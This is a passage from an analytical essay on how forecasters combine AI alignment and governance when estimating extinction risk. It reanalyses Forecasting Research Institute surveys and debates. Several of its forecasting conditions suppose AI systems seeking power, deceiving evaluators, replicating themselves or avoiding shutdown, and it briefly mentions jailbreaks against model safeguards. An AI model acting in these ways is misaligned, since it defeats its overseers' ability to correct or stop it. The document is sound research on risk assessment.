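Asking about three levels of each factor allows a stronger test, which Loftus takes from measurement theory. Suppose alignment and governance simply add up on some scale. If poor alignment with middling governance is riskier than middling alignment with poor governance, and middling alignment with good governance is riskier than good alignment with middling governance, then poor alignment with good governance must be riskier than good alignment with poor governance. This follows from adding the first two inequalities and canceling the terms that appear on both sides. In one of Loftus's invented examples, the first two comparisons hold (70% against 65%, and 45% against 35%) but the third fails (50% against 55%). No change of scale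 can remove that interaction, even though improving either factor always lowers the risk.

### Which scale suits which purpose

Percentage points are the right scale for deciding what to fund. With about 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk is roughly 80 million expected deaths, whether the risk starts at 90% or 2%. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses would cure five extra people in the second group and only three in the first.

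The same reasoning applies to the forecaster with the 40% risk. A program that raised the chance of adequate governance by 10 percentage points would lower the risk by 2 points if alignment were inadequate and by 1.2 points if it were adequate. The program is therefore worth more when alignment looks likely to fail, although governance removes a larger proportion of the risk when alignment succeeds. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson et al., 2023) quotes a guideline for reporting epidemiological studies, which describes a consensus that absolute risks suit public health decisions better. Yet only one of the 75 studies in a review that VanderWeele and Knol cite reported an interaction in points, probably because standard software produces the ratio version automatically.

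Ratios are better for studying how someone reasons, because they don't change when a doubt lowers all four answers by the same proportion. They also fit the common view of a disaster as a series of steps that must all happen. A forecaster might think that catastrophe requires an AI system to seek power and then to get enough resources to succeed. If alignment makes only the first step less likely, governance makes only the second less likely, and the steps are independent, R is exactly 1. VanderWeele and Knol work through an example of a disease with two such stages, but warn against inferring the mechanism from the ratio, since other mechanisms can also produce a ratio of 1.

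Ratios also have some psychological support. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite research, building on work by Patricia Cheng, in which people carry causal knowledge from one setting to another much as they would if they followed Sheps's rule. The case for odds is partly psychological too. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* describes a model in which the mind represents probabilities as the logarithm of their odds, on a scale cut off at both ends. That model concerns judgments of relative frequency, which may be a poor guide to forecasts about the year 2100. If the cutoff applies to forecasts, skeptics' tiny probabilities would be especially hard to interpret.

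For risks below about 10%, it hardly matters whether we use ratios or odds, because the two are nearly equal. The choice matters for concerned experts, whose answers may be high enough to reach the 100% limit. Odds are safer there, and they give the same verdict whether the question asks about catastrophe or survival. However, they do not fully cancel a shared doubt. The skeptic whose answers were a hundredth of the expert's has an odds index of 0.80, compared with the expert's 0.93, although the skeptic and the expert agree about how the protections combine.

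VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interactions in both percentage points and ratios, and preferably the underlying risks as well. For AI forecasts, that means publishing each person's four answers, from which readers can calculate all three indices. With relative risks alone, they can calculate R and the sign of I, but they also need the forecaster's overall risk to calculate the size of I and the odds index.

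## What have forecasters answered when several conditions were combined?

In the last stage of the conditional trees study by McCaslin and colleagues, in early 2024, seven skeptical superforecasters estimated the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 in sixteen situations. The situations differed in which of four possible warning signs occurred, such as AI systems killing more than a million people. The exercise had the same form as the two-by-two table, but with four conditions instead of two, and none of the four was simply "alignment is adequate" or "governance is adequate".

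### From interviews to questions

The study's researchers first looked for events that would change people's minds about AI risk. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters individually for about an hour each. Thirteen of the experts put the risk of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%, so the researchers included the superforecasters to bring in lower estimates.

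Each interviewee first gave an overall probability of extinction. They then brainstormed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by some date, often 2030, and that would raise their estimate the most. They chose the best one and gave their probability of extinction if it happened. The interviewer usually repeated this for two later dates, to trace a path of increasingly worrying signs. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

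A team of question writers turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions with clear yes-or-no answers. This sometimes changed what an idea covered. One interviewee imagined that AI would lock many people out of some important administrative system and that the response would be inadequate. The finished question leaves out the response and asks only whether, by 2030, AI systems will have done something like keeping 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from voting, or restricting the movements of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months.

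To shorten the list, eight superforecasters ranked the questions, spending about a minute on each. Five people who knew the concerned experts' views well also ranked them on the experts' behalf, but they were poor stand-ins, since their ratings of the questions about 2030 tended to be the opposite of those the experts later gave. Thirteen questions remained, including two that the researchers had taken from a forecasting site.

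In July 2023 the superforecasters answered all thirteen questions and were told to spend about 20 minutes on each, while 11 experts each answered a random three or six. Everyone gave the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. If these implied a higher risk than the person's overall forecast, they were asked to revise. A follow-up survey for the superforecasters included two more questions from the interviews.

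The researchers ranked the questions by how much a forecaster could expect to learn from the answer, as a percentage of the most that person could learn. A question scores well if the event it asks about is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot. By this measure, the interview questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting sites.

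So few people took part that one answer could decide a ranking. One superforecaster thought the administrative lockout had only a 0.5% chance of happening, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it did. The question scored 25% for that person. Its average score was 3.55%, the highest for any 2030 question, and most of that came from this one response.

### Sixteen combinations

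For the final survey, the researchers chose four of the superforecasters' highest-scoring questions. The relative risks below are averages from the earlier surveys, in which people considered each question separately.

| Warning sign | What has to happen | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative lockout, by 2030 | AI systems cut many people off from voting, travel, money, the internet, housing or jobs | 13.4 |
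| Extinction-level pathogens feasible, by 2030 | Many experts on a panel think such a pathogen will be possible within 70 years, for under $5 million | 1.9 |
| Power-seeking AI, by 2050 | Developers have to shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2.4 |
| AI-caused deaths with an ineffectual response, by 2050 | AI kills more than a million people and the world does little to prevent a repeat | 23.2 |

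Seven of the eight superforecasters took part between February and May 2024. They estimated how likely each of the sixteen combinations was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. They could see their earlier answers in the spreadsheet and revise them. For each combination, the researchers then averaged the seven likelihoods and, separately, the seven extinction risks.

These averages implied an overall risk of extinction by AI of 0.94%. The risk fell to about 0.3% (0.3 times as high) if none of the four signs appeared, and rose to about 10% (10.7 times as high) if all four did, including AI killing over a million people and the world failing to respond. Even that 10% is below the concerned experts' average overall forecast in 2023, which was about 17%.

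### Two signs at a time

McCaslin and colleagues also reduced the sixteen combinations to four by looking only at the pathogens and the deaths. This gives a two-by-two table, although its conditions are hazards rather than protections. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both conditions would occur, and the risk in that case was 6.21%. If neither occurred, the risk was roughly 0.47%, about half the overall figure.

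The study gives the values for the two mixed cells, where only one sign appears, in a diagram but not in its text. Without them, the interaction index I and the ratio index R cannot be calculated exactly. The other values still narrow the possibilities, because the four cells must average 0.94%.

In the earlier surveys, the superforecasters gave the pathogens a 39% chance and the deaths a 6% chance. If they still held roughly those views in 2024, about 36% of futures would have only the pathogens, 3% only the deaths, and 58% neither. The two cases where only one occurs would then have to contribute about 0.49 percentage points of the overall 0.94%, so choosing a value for one case determines the value for the other.

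| Assumed risk, deaths only | Implied risk, pathogens only | I, in points | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | +4.4 | 2.3 |
| 2.5% | 1.1% | +3.0 | 1.0 |
| 4% | 1.0% | +1.7 | 0.7 |
| 6% | 0.8% | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Measured in percentage points, I is almost certainly positive. It is positive unless the risk with deaths alone is above about 5.8%, and that risk can hardly be much higher, since the risk with both signs is only 6.21%. The two hazards therefore seem to do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms, which makes preventing one a substitute for preventing the other. Measured in ratios, the two could be complements or substitutes, depending on whether the risk with deaths alone is above or below about 2.6%.

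This result is based on the average answers of only seven people, all of them skeptics, and may not hold for any one of them. McCaslin and colleagues did not give the combinations survey to the concerned experts because it took so much work.

### From 1,400 to 10.7

If each sign multiplied the risk by the same amount regardless of the others, all four together would multiply it by about 1,400, the product of the four relative risks from the earlier surveys. The combinations survey found a relative risk of 10.7 for all four, which is lower than the relative risk for the administrative lockout alone.

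One possible explanation is saturation, in which each new alarm adds less because earlier ones have already raised the risk. Some shortfall is unavoidable, since 1,400 times the superforecasters' 2023 average of 0.25% would be 350%, and a probability cannot exceed 100%. But saturation may explain little of the shortfall, because the 1,400 depends heavily on a few extreme answers.

The forecaster who went from 0.1% to 10% after an administrative lockout gave a relative risk of 100. The other seven forecasters' relative risks averaged about 1, and three of them did not change their forecasts. Leaving out the answer of 100 lowers the product from 1,400 to about 110.

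The baseline also changed between the two surveys. One superforecaster's overall forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five stayed the same. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the months between, or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios, may have changed the two forecasters' minds. The risk with all four signs, about 10%, is 10.7 times the new average but 40 times the old one. The new baseline therefore explains at most a factor of about 3.8, and probably less, because people who raised their overall forecasts probably raised their conditional ones too.

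That leaves a gap between 110 and 40, a factor of 2.7. The relative risk of 23.2 for AI-caused deaths also depended heavily on one extreme answer, this time among seven people. If the other six averaged below about 8.5, excluding that answer would close the gap, and saturation would not be needed to explain it. This comparison is rough because the 10.7 may include equally extreme answers from the same people.

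Averaging can also create a large product that no forecaster believes. For example, one forecaster might think sign A multiplies the risk by 100 and sign B doesn't change it, while another thinks the opposite. Both would agree that the two signs together multiply the risk by 100. But the average relative risk is 50.5 for each sign, and multiplying those averages gives about 2,550.

Something similar happened with the administrative lockout, to which the superforecasters gave an average chance of 16% and an average relative risk of 13.4. No forecaster could consistently hold both views, because an event with a 16% chance can multiply the risk by at most 6.25. At that point, all of the risk comes from cases where the event happens.

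The two surveys also averaged relative risks differently. In 2023, the researchers calculated each person's relative risk and then averaged the results, so someone who raised their forecast from 0.1% to 10% could dominate the average. In 2024, they averaged the probabilities first and then divided one average by the other. If the other seven superforecasters had left their forecasts unchanged after an administrative lockout, the eight answers would give a relative risk of about 13 by the 2023 method and about 6 by the 2024 method.

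The later method gives more weight to people with high overall forecasts. The superforecaster at 4.2% contributes at least three-quarters of the sum of the seven overall forecasts, and that person's forecast could rise only 24-fold before reaching 100%. The method can also inflate the overall figure, because it may combine one person's high likelihood for a scenario with another person's high risk estimate. The reported changes show that the seven overall forecasts average at most about 0.8%, but the averaged table implies 0.94%.

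The shortfall may also be partly because the signs overlap. If two signs tend to appear together, seeing the second adds less information once the first has appeared. For the pathogens and the deaths, though, the overlap seems small. If they were independent, the earlier forecasts of 39% and 6% would imply a 2.3% chance of both happening, close to the 2.82% that the superforecasters gave in 2024.

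A better test of saturation would compare each person's sixteen answers with one another. Each person estimated the risk with each sign alone and with all four in the same survey, so neither the changed baseline nor the averaging would affect the comparison. The institute has released the survey data, so this test should be possible.

### Warning signs are not protections

Superforecasters filled in a table of this kind for the combinations survey, but it covered warning signs rather than alignment and governance. A warning sign is evidence about how dangerous the world is, whereas alignment and governance are things that people could improve. For example, learning that AI developers had shut down a power-seeking system might raise a forecaster's estimate of the danger because it shows that such systems exist, even though the shutdown itself made the world safer.

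That question comes closest to measuring a failure of alignment, but a "yes" also requires the developers to notice the problem and try to stop the system. A "yes" is therefore bad news about alignment but some good news about control. A "no" could mean that AI systems never sought power, or that they sought it without anyone noticing.

The question about AI-caused deaths has a similar problem because it combines a disaster with a failure of governance. For a "yes", AI systems must kill more than a million people within a year, and an expert panel must find that nobody in control intended it. Within two years, a panel must also conclude that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10%. A "no" could mean that no such disaster happened, that someone caused it on purpose, or that governments responded well, so a forecaster's answers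 cannot show how much an effective response would have helped.

The response to a warning shot could matter a great deal. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the results, a reader, Will Aldred, asked why the experts thought an administrative lockout would make extinction more likely, when it might frighten governments into action and lower the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might not expect this kind of warning shot to provoke a useful response. In the 2023 debate, the concerned participants said that warning shots that killed large numbers of people or caused great damage would lower their forecasts, mostly for the reason Aldred gave. The question about AI-caused deaths specifies an ineffectual response, which may partly explain its high relative risk among the superforecasters.

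Ten of the 25 alignment questions from the interviews joined two different themes, eight of them with "and". McCaslin and colleagues point out that without knowing how two conditions are related, nobody can tell whether their joint effect is more or less than the sum of their separate effects. People also use "and" to make a question more specific, so the word does not show that an interviewee thinks catastrophe requires both conditions. One question that combined hard alignment with political neglect narrowly missed selection for the sixteen combinations, but even if the researchers had included it, a single yes-or-no answer would have covered both parts.

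### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts about protections in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarizes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The survey asked how large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

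The median expert put that risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

The experts also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus. The median risk there was 1.25%. They then supposed that society had adopted two measures:

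- AI companies keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody can download and alter them, and add safeguards against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules).
- The law in major economies requires companies that make synthetic DNA and similar genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

With both measures in place, the median risk fell to 0.4%, almost back to the original figure.

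In the notation of the two-by-two table, r00 is 1.25% and r11 is 0.4%. The institute's summary does not give the risk with AI safeguards alone or with DNA screening alone (r10 and r01), so we cannot tell whether the experts considered the two measures substitutes or complements. Together the measures lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, so if neither ever raises the risk, the interaction index must lie between −0.85 and +0.85.

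It is possible to work out which answers would settle the question. Suppose the two measures were equally effective on their own.

| Risk with either measure alone | In points | In ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.71% | Substitutes | Substitutes |
| 0.71% to 0.825% | Substitutes | Complements |
| Above 0.825% | Complements | Complements |

There is some reason to expect a figure near 0.71%. An attacker might need both usable instructions from an AI model and genetic material from a supplier. If each measure blocked the same share of attempts at its own step whether or not the other was in place, R would be 1 and the measures would be substitutes when measured in percentage points. But the measures might not work independently, because an attacker stopped at one step might find a way around it, or a capable AI might help them avoid the screening.

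An index calculated from the median answers might not describe any individual expert, because the medians for the four cells could come from four different experts. The institute would have to calculate the index for each expert and then report how the results varied.

A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute linked forecasts like these to a real experiment, Active Site's randomized trial of how access to language models affected people's laboratory skills. According to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their predictions of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that the chance of an outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful. Researchers could check that conditional forecast by repeating the trial and asking the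 same forecasters again.

Even with all four cells, the epidemic study would compare two kinds of governance. Requiring DNA companies to screen orders is clearly governance, and so is a company's decision to keep its model proprietary. Safeguards against jailbreaks are more technical, but adequate alignment requires that a model not seek power on its own, and these safeguards only stop it from obeying a dangerous user.

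## How do the two camps react when alignment is hard and politicians ignore it?

The July 2023 survey by McCaslin and colleagues included three questions that relate more closely to alignment and governance than the four warning signs do. "No aligned AGI" roughly describes a failure of alignment, and "Failing institutions" is loosely related to a failure of governance. "High AI spending, alignment hard, political disinterest" combines a technical problem with political neglect, so it resembles the cell of the two-by-two table in which neither protection is adequate. Members of both camps answered all three questions, but the questions match the table only roughly, and the match depends on the definitions.

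| Question and code | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| No aligned AGI (CX70) | By 2070, there is no AI system that answers hard questions in many subjects, programs well, passes the best alignment tests and convinces safety researchers that it is "truly rather than deceptively aligned" |
| Failing institutions (HS50) | By 2050, the richest 1% of Americans give away a share of their income or wealth at least 40% smaller than in 2022, or the US or EU falls at least 10 points on a corruption index, or autocracy's share of the world's countries or people grows by at least 40% |
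| High AI spending, alignment hard, political disinterest (VL70) | By 2070, world spending on computing for AI has reached a total of $1 trillion. Within three years of that point, most of an expert panel strongly agrees that alignment "appears to be difficult" and that most economically useful systems would be dangerous. In those years the US Congress also mentions AI safety much less than it mentioned Covid in 2021 |

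The last of these is called the joint condition below.

### What the averages imply

Multiplying a camp's overall forecast by its average relative risk gives the implied risk of extinction if the event happens. McCaslin and colleagues used this method for their diagram of the experts' views. The risk if the event does not happen can then be calculated, because the two risks, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must add up to the overall forecast. That forecast was 16.8% for the concerned experts and 0.25% for the skeptics.

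| Question | Camp (respondents) | Probability of the event | Relative risk | Implied risk if it happens | Implied risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI | Concerned (6) | 46% | 1.5 | 25% | 10% |
| | Skeptics (8) | 34% | 0.8 | 0.20% | 0.28% |
| Failing institutions | Concerned (6) | 43% | 0.9 | 15% | 18% |
| | Skeptics (8) | 31% | 1.0 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Joint condition | Concerned (5) | 19% | 4.2 | 71% | 4% |
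| | Skeptics (8) | 38% | 1.3 | 0.33% | 0.20% |

For the concerned experts, the joint condition multiplies the risk by 4.2, from 16.8% to about 71%. Since they give the condition a 19% chance, it accounts for 13.4 of the 16.8 percentage points in their overall forecast. The remaining 3.4 points come from the other 81% of futures, where the risk averages about 4%.

Comparing the concerned experts' relative risk of 4.2 directly with the skeptics' 1.3 exaggerates the difference between the camps. A relative risk can't exceed 1 divided by the event's probability, so the maximum is 5.3 for the concerned experts, who give the joint condition a 19% probability, and 2.6 for the skeptics, who give it 38%. The share of each camp's total risk that falls under the joint condition is a fairer comparison. Based on each camp's averages, that share is 80% for the concerned experts and 49% for the skeptics.

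### Do the concerned experts see substitutes?

Suppose the joint condition is the "neither" cell, so that r00 is 71% and the other three cells average 4%. For alignment and governance to be complements in percentage points, the risks in the two mixed cells, r10 and r01, would have to add up to more than 71%. That is possible only if one of the mixed cells had less than about a 5% chance of occurring. Otherwise, the mixed cells would contribute more risk than the overall forecast allows. The interaction index I is therefore probably positive, which points toward substitutes.

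The ratio index R could still indicate either substitutes or complements. If the experts gave each mixed situation a 20% chance and an 8% risk, and put the risk with both protections at 0.5%, their overall forecast would stay the same and R would be about 0.55, which indicates complements.

The answers about aligned AGI are also inconsistent with the extreme view that alignment alone is enough. Even if an aligned AGI exists by 2070, the concerned experts' implied risk is about 10%, more than half of their overall forecast. That figure averages over good and bad governance, so it is not r10, but it would be near zero if they thought alignment was sufficient.

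The wording may explain part of the remaining risk, because it requires only that one aligned system exist somewhere. One company could build that system while a rival released a dangerous one. Adequate alignment in the two-by-two table is a much stronger condition because it applies to AI systems in general.

The answers to the two questions can't be combined to solve for the missing cells because they are inconsistent. Futures without an aligned AGI account for 46% × 25%, or about 11.6 points of risk. The joint condition accounts for 13.4 points, although it is supposed to cover only some of those futures. Solving for the cell with adequate governance and inadequate alignment therefore gives an impossible risk of about −7%.

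One explanation is that the two questions went to different, randomly chosen experts. Another is that alignment can look hard without having failed. The panel gives its verdict within three years of the spending milestone, but researchers have until 2070 to produce an aligned system, so some futures could meet the joint condition and still contain an aligned AGI.

"Failing institutions" does not help to fill the table either. The concerned experts' relative risk of 0.9 would mean that worse institutions make extinction slightly less likely, but charity, corruption and autocracy are poor measures of AI policy. An autocracy might control its AI companies more tightly than a healthy democracy does. One person could also account for the average, which would be 0.9 if five of the six experts left their forecasts unchanged and the sixth cut theirs by 60%.

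McCaslin and colleagues drew this question at random from those that had ranked in the bottom half for both camps, to check whether their filter was discarding good questions. In the main survey, it came last among the experts' questions about 2040 to 2070.

### The skeptics' nearly flat answers

The skeptics' implied risks all lie between 0.2% and 0.33%, whether or not each event happens, so they barely vary in percentage points. The skeptics thought the joint condition was twice as likely as the concerned experts did, but it would raise their forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

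The choice of panel might help explain why the skeptics thought the condition likely but not very alarming. The 2022 leadership of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study and much other work on AI risk, would nominate its members. A skeptic could expect such a panel to call alignment difficult in most futures, including safe ones. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that skeptics tend to see alignment as an ordinary technical problem that people will probably solve when they need to. For someone with that view, a panel's warning that the problem looks hard is weak evidence that it will go unsolved.

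The implied risk is still about 1.6 times as high with the joint condition as without it. When the researchers compared each skeptic's score for a question with that person's scores for other questions, the joint condition ranked first among the later questions. So the skeptics as a group seem to have found it relatively informative, even though it changed their forecasts very little.

Their relative risk of 0.8 for "No aligned AGI" looks stranger, since it means they saw less risk if there was no aligned AGI. At least two of the eight must have lowered their forecasts, because if only one had dropped to zero and the rest had not changed, the average would be about 0.9. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that these respondents took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI of any kind.

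This could hide a belief that misalignment is dangerous. Suppose a skeptic gives a 17% chance to a world without AGI, where the risk is zero, and a 17% chance to a world with only unaligned AGI, where the risk is 0.4%. Together these worlds make up the skeptics' 34% and have an average risk of 0.2%. That average is below the overall forecast of 0.25%, even though the skeptic puts the risk at 0.4% with unaligned AGI and 0.28% with aligned AGI.

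The same mixture could make the concerned experts' figure too low. If a third of their 46% were futures with no AGI and no risk, the risk in futures with only unaligned AGI would be about 38%, not 25%. Extinction also biases the figure upward, because it can itself cause a "yes". If AI killed everyone in 2050, no aligned AGI would exist in 2070.

In 2023, the capability requirements left plenty of room for a "no AGI" interpretation. The question's background notes cited a GPT-3 model that scored 43.9% on a test where an AGI would need 90%. Leading models have since become far better at answering questions and programming. A forecaster answering today would have to think mainly about the alignment requirements, so the skeptics' 0.8 may no longer hold.

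Their individual answers were not very stable even in 2023. For all three questions, scores from the quick ranking correlated only weakly (between 0.1 and 0.4) with scores from the main survey two months later.

### How much neglect counts as political disinterest?

The political half of the joint condition is easy to meet. Congress counts as uninterested unless, in some year of the three-year period, its mentions of AI safety and alignment come within 20% of its mentions of Covid and the pandemic in 2021. A Congress that mentioned AI safety three-quarters as often as it had mentioned Covid would still count as uninterested. Word counts are also a weak measure of policy, since legislators can talk about a danger without acting, or leave the work to regulators and other governments.

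If forecasters expected Congress to fall short of the Covid level almost regardless of events, the joint condition mostly measured whether alignment looks hard. The gap between 71% and 4% would then be the effect of technical difficulty under ordinary politics. To tell substitutes from complements, we would also need to know how much good governance could help when alignment is hard, and the gap would not show that. The survey did not ask about the two halves of the condition separately, so its averages can't rule out this possibility.

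The interviewee who proposed the question imagined a scenario in which political leaders treated safety as less important than staying competitive, and more than 20% of the world's computing power was outside the US and Europe. The final wording left out competitiveness and the location of computing power.

The spending milestone may also arrive long before the 2070 deadline. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to total about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that the total since 2022 could reach $1.8 trillion. Epoch AI, a research group, puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Total investment covers more than computing, so these figures do not prove that the milestone has passed. If it passed in 2026, the three-year period would end in 2029. Anyone who answered in 2023 with the 2050s or 2060s in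 mind was imagining a very different political situation.

### Does 4.2 describe the five experts?

Only five concerned experts assessed the joint condition, and their opinions could have differed widely even though their relative risk averaged 4.2. One way to check is to look at the study's scores for how much each person expected to learn. For the joint condition, the five experts averaged 10.2% of the maximum score.

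Here are three invented panels of five experts. All three match the published averages: an overall risk of 16.8%, a 19% chance of the joint condition and a relative risk of 4.2.

- **Identical views:** All five experts hold exactly the average view.
- **One strong answer:** Four experts put the overall risk at 20%, give the condition a 22.5% chance and would not change their forecast. The fifth puts the risk at 4% and gives the condition a 5% chance, but would go to 68% if it happened.
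- **Unlikely but alarming:** All five put the overall risk at 16.8%. Four give the condition only a 5% chance but would go to 84%. The fifth gives it a 75% chance and would not change.

| Panel | Average risk if it happens | Average risk if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical views | 71% | 4% | 43% |
| One strong answer | 30% | 16% | 12% |
| Unlikely but alarming | 71% | 14% | 10% |

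The published score of 10.2% is far below 43%, so the experts cannot all have held the average view. The two figures are much closer in the other two panels. In both, the average risk without the joint condition is around 15%, which makes the implied figure of 4% doubtful. McCaslin and colleagues warn that average relative risks can give quite a different picture from the scores, which they calculated for each person before averaging.

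Another of their measures suggests that only one of the five concerned experts gave a strong answer. Compared with the same experts' scores for other questions, the joint condition scored very slightly below average, even though its raw score was the second highest in the survey. If four of the five had expected to learn a lot from it, it would probably have scored well above average. One expert who expected to learn a lot and four who expected to learn little would produce roughly the observed result. In that case, the evidence for substitutes comes mainly from one person, and the other four reacted about as little as the skeptics did.

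The concerned experts' response to "No aligned AGI" seems to have been more widely shared. It had their highest average score, 14.7%, and none of the six gave an extremely high relative risk. An expert with exactly the average view would have scored only about 5%, so some must have seen a much sharper contrast between futures with and without aligned AGI than the implied 25% and 10%.

Even so, neither camp's average scores differed by a statistically significant amount between any two questions. The closest to significance was the experts' gap between "No aligned AGI" and "Failing institutions", with a p-value of 0.638 after correction for multiple comparisons. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it is wary of reading too much into any single number from so few experts. McCaslin and colleagues opened four of the study's other questions to the public on forecasting sites in 2024, so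 that follow-up did not provide a larger sample for these three.

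## Do the camps differ over the combination rule or over the odds of failure?

In the 2023 debate, the concerned group's final median forecast was 20%, about 170 times the skeptics' 0.12%. The camps might disagree about how likely alignment and governance are to fail, or about how dangerous each of the four situations would be. They could disagree about danger and still use the same combination rule, if one camp thinks all four risks are far higher.

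### Separating likelihood from danger

Here are two invented forecasters, a skeptic (D) and a concerned expert (E), whose overall forecasts are close to those of the two camps.

| Situation | D's likelihood | D's risk | E's likelihood | E's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both adequate | 80% | 0.02% | 20% | 1% |
| Alignment only | 5% | 0.12% | 15% | 6% |
| Governance only | 5% | 0.12% | 15% | 6% |
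| Neither | 10% | 0.72% | 50% | 36% |
| **Overall forecast** | | **0.1%** | | **20%** |

D's overall forecast would rise from 0.1% to 0.4% if D adopted only E's likelihoods, and to 5% if D adopted only E's cell risks. Adopting both would raise it to 20%. The likelihoods therefore account for a factor of 4 and the cell risks for a factor of 50, which multiply to give the 200-fold gap.

This split is exact only because each of D's cell risks is one-fiftieth of E's. In percentage points, the amount of the gap that comes from the likelihoods depends on whose cell risks are used. Switching from D's likelihoods to E's adds 0.3 points with D's cell risks, but 15 points with E's.

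D and E agree about the combination rule, at least in ratios. Both think each protection divides the risk by six, whether or not the other is in place, so the ratio index R is 1 for both.

A disagreement about the rule alone would create a much smaller gap. Suppose E keeps the same likelihoods and the same risks of 36% with neither protection and 1% with both. If E thought either protection was enough, the mixed situations would also carry a 1% risk, and the overall forecast would be 18.5%. If E thought both were needed, the mixed situations would carry a 36% risk, and the forecast would be 29%. The rule affects only the two mixed situations, so switching between these extremes less than doubles E's forecast. That difference could matter a great deal to a funder, but it can't explain most of the gap between 0.12% and 20%.

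### The ceiling that a low forecast imposes

A low overall forecast limits how dangerous any one situation can be, for the same reason that an event's relative risk cannot exceed 1 divided by its probability. The overall forecast is the sum of four contributions, none of which can be negative, so the contribution from the "neither" cell (w00 × r00) cannot exceed the total. Dividing by the likelihood gives

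r00 ≤ overall forecast / w00.

A skeptic who puts the overall risk at 0.12% and the chance of both factors failing at 5% can therefore put the risk when both fail at no more than 0.12% / 0.05, or 2.4%, and it can be that high only if the other three situations carry no risk. If the chance of both failing is 25%, the maximum falls to 0.48%. To agree with E that the risk is 36% when both fail, the skeptic would have to put the chance of both failing at no more than about 1 in 300.

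A skeptic with a very low forecast must therefore believe that a double failure is extremely unlikely, or that humanity would almost certainly survive one. The overall forecast can't show which, and the median hides how widely the skeptics' final forecasts ranged, from 0.0001% to 2%. If the chance of a double failure is 5%, the risk given a double failure can be at most 0.002% for the lowest forecaster and 40% for the highest. The highest forecaster could agree with E that the risk is 36% when both protections fail, but would then have to put the average risk in the other three situations at about 0.2%.

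### What the debate found

Rosenberg and colleagues investigated whether the camps disagreed about AI risk because they expected different things to happen by 2030. The participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed. A peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

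The researchers asked participants 37 forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. For each event, participants estimated its probability and the probability of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not. The researchers never asked about two events together, so the answers cannot measure a combination rule directly.

If the camps differed only about likelihoods, learning the right fact would bring their forecasts closer. In an invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about how likely that growth is. On the researchers' measure of expected convergence, a question about that growth scores 99% of the maximum.

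The best real question scored about 5%. It was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that reduction would come from concerned participants becoming less worried if the testers found no such abilities.

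This counts against the idea that the camps differ only about the near future. It's weaker evidence about the two-by-two table, because news from 2030 may be little help in predicting whether alignment and governance will be adequate in 2060. Two people who agreed about the risk in all four cells could still disagree widely in 2030 if they expected different things to happen later.

### Sorting the four disagreements

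Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the gap between the camps to four disagreements: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will acquire dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Only some of these concern alignment or governance.

Both camps expected powerful AI by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. "Powerful" meant better than humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The camps disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median skeptic said 2450. The skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and delays in adoption.

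The table does not include this disagreement. If no AI can overpower humanity before 2100, there will be no takeover by then, however bad alignment and governance are. A forecaster who thinks this is likely will give a lower risk in all four cells, but the combination rule will stay much the same. The disagreement also helps explain why the camps' forecasts were much closer when they covered a broader set of bad outcomes over a thousand years.

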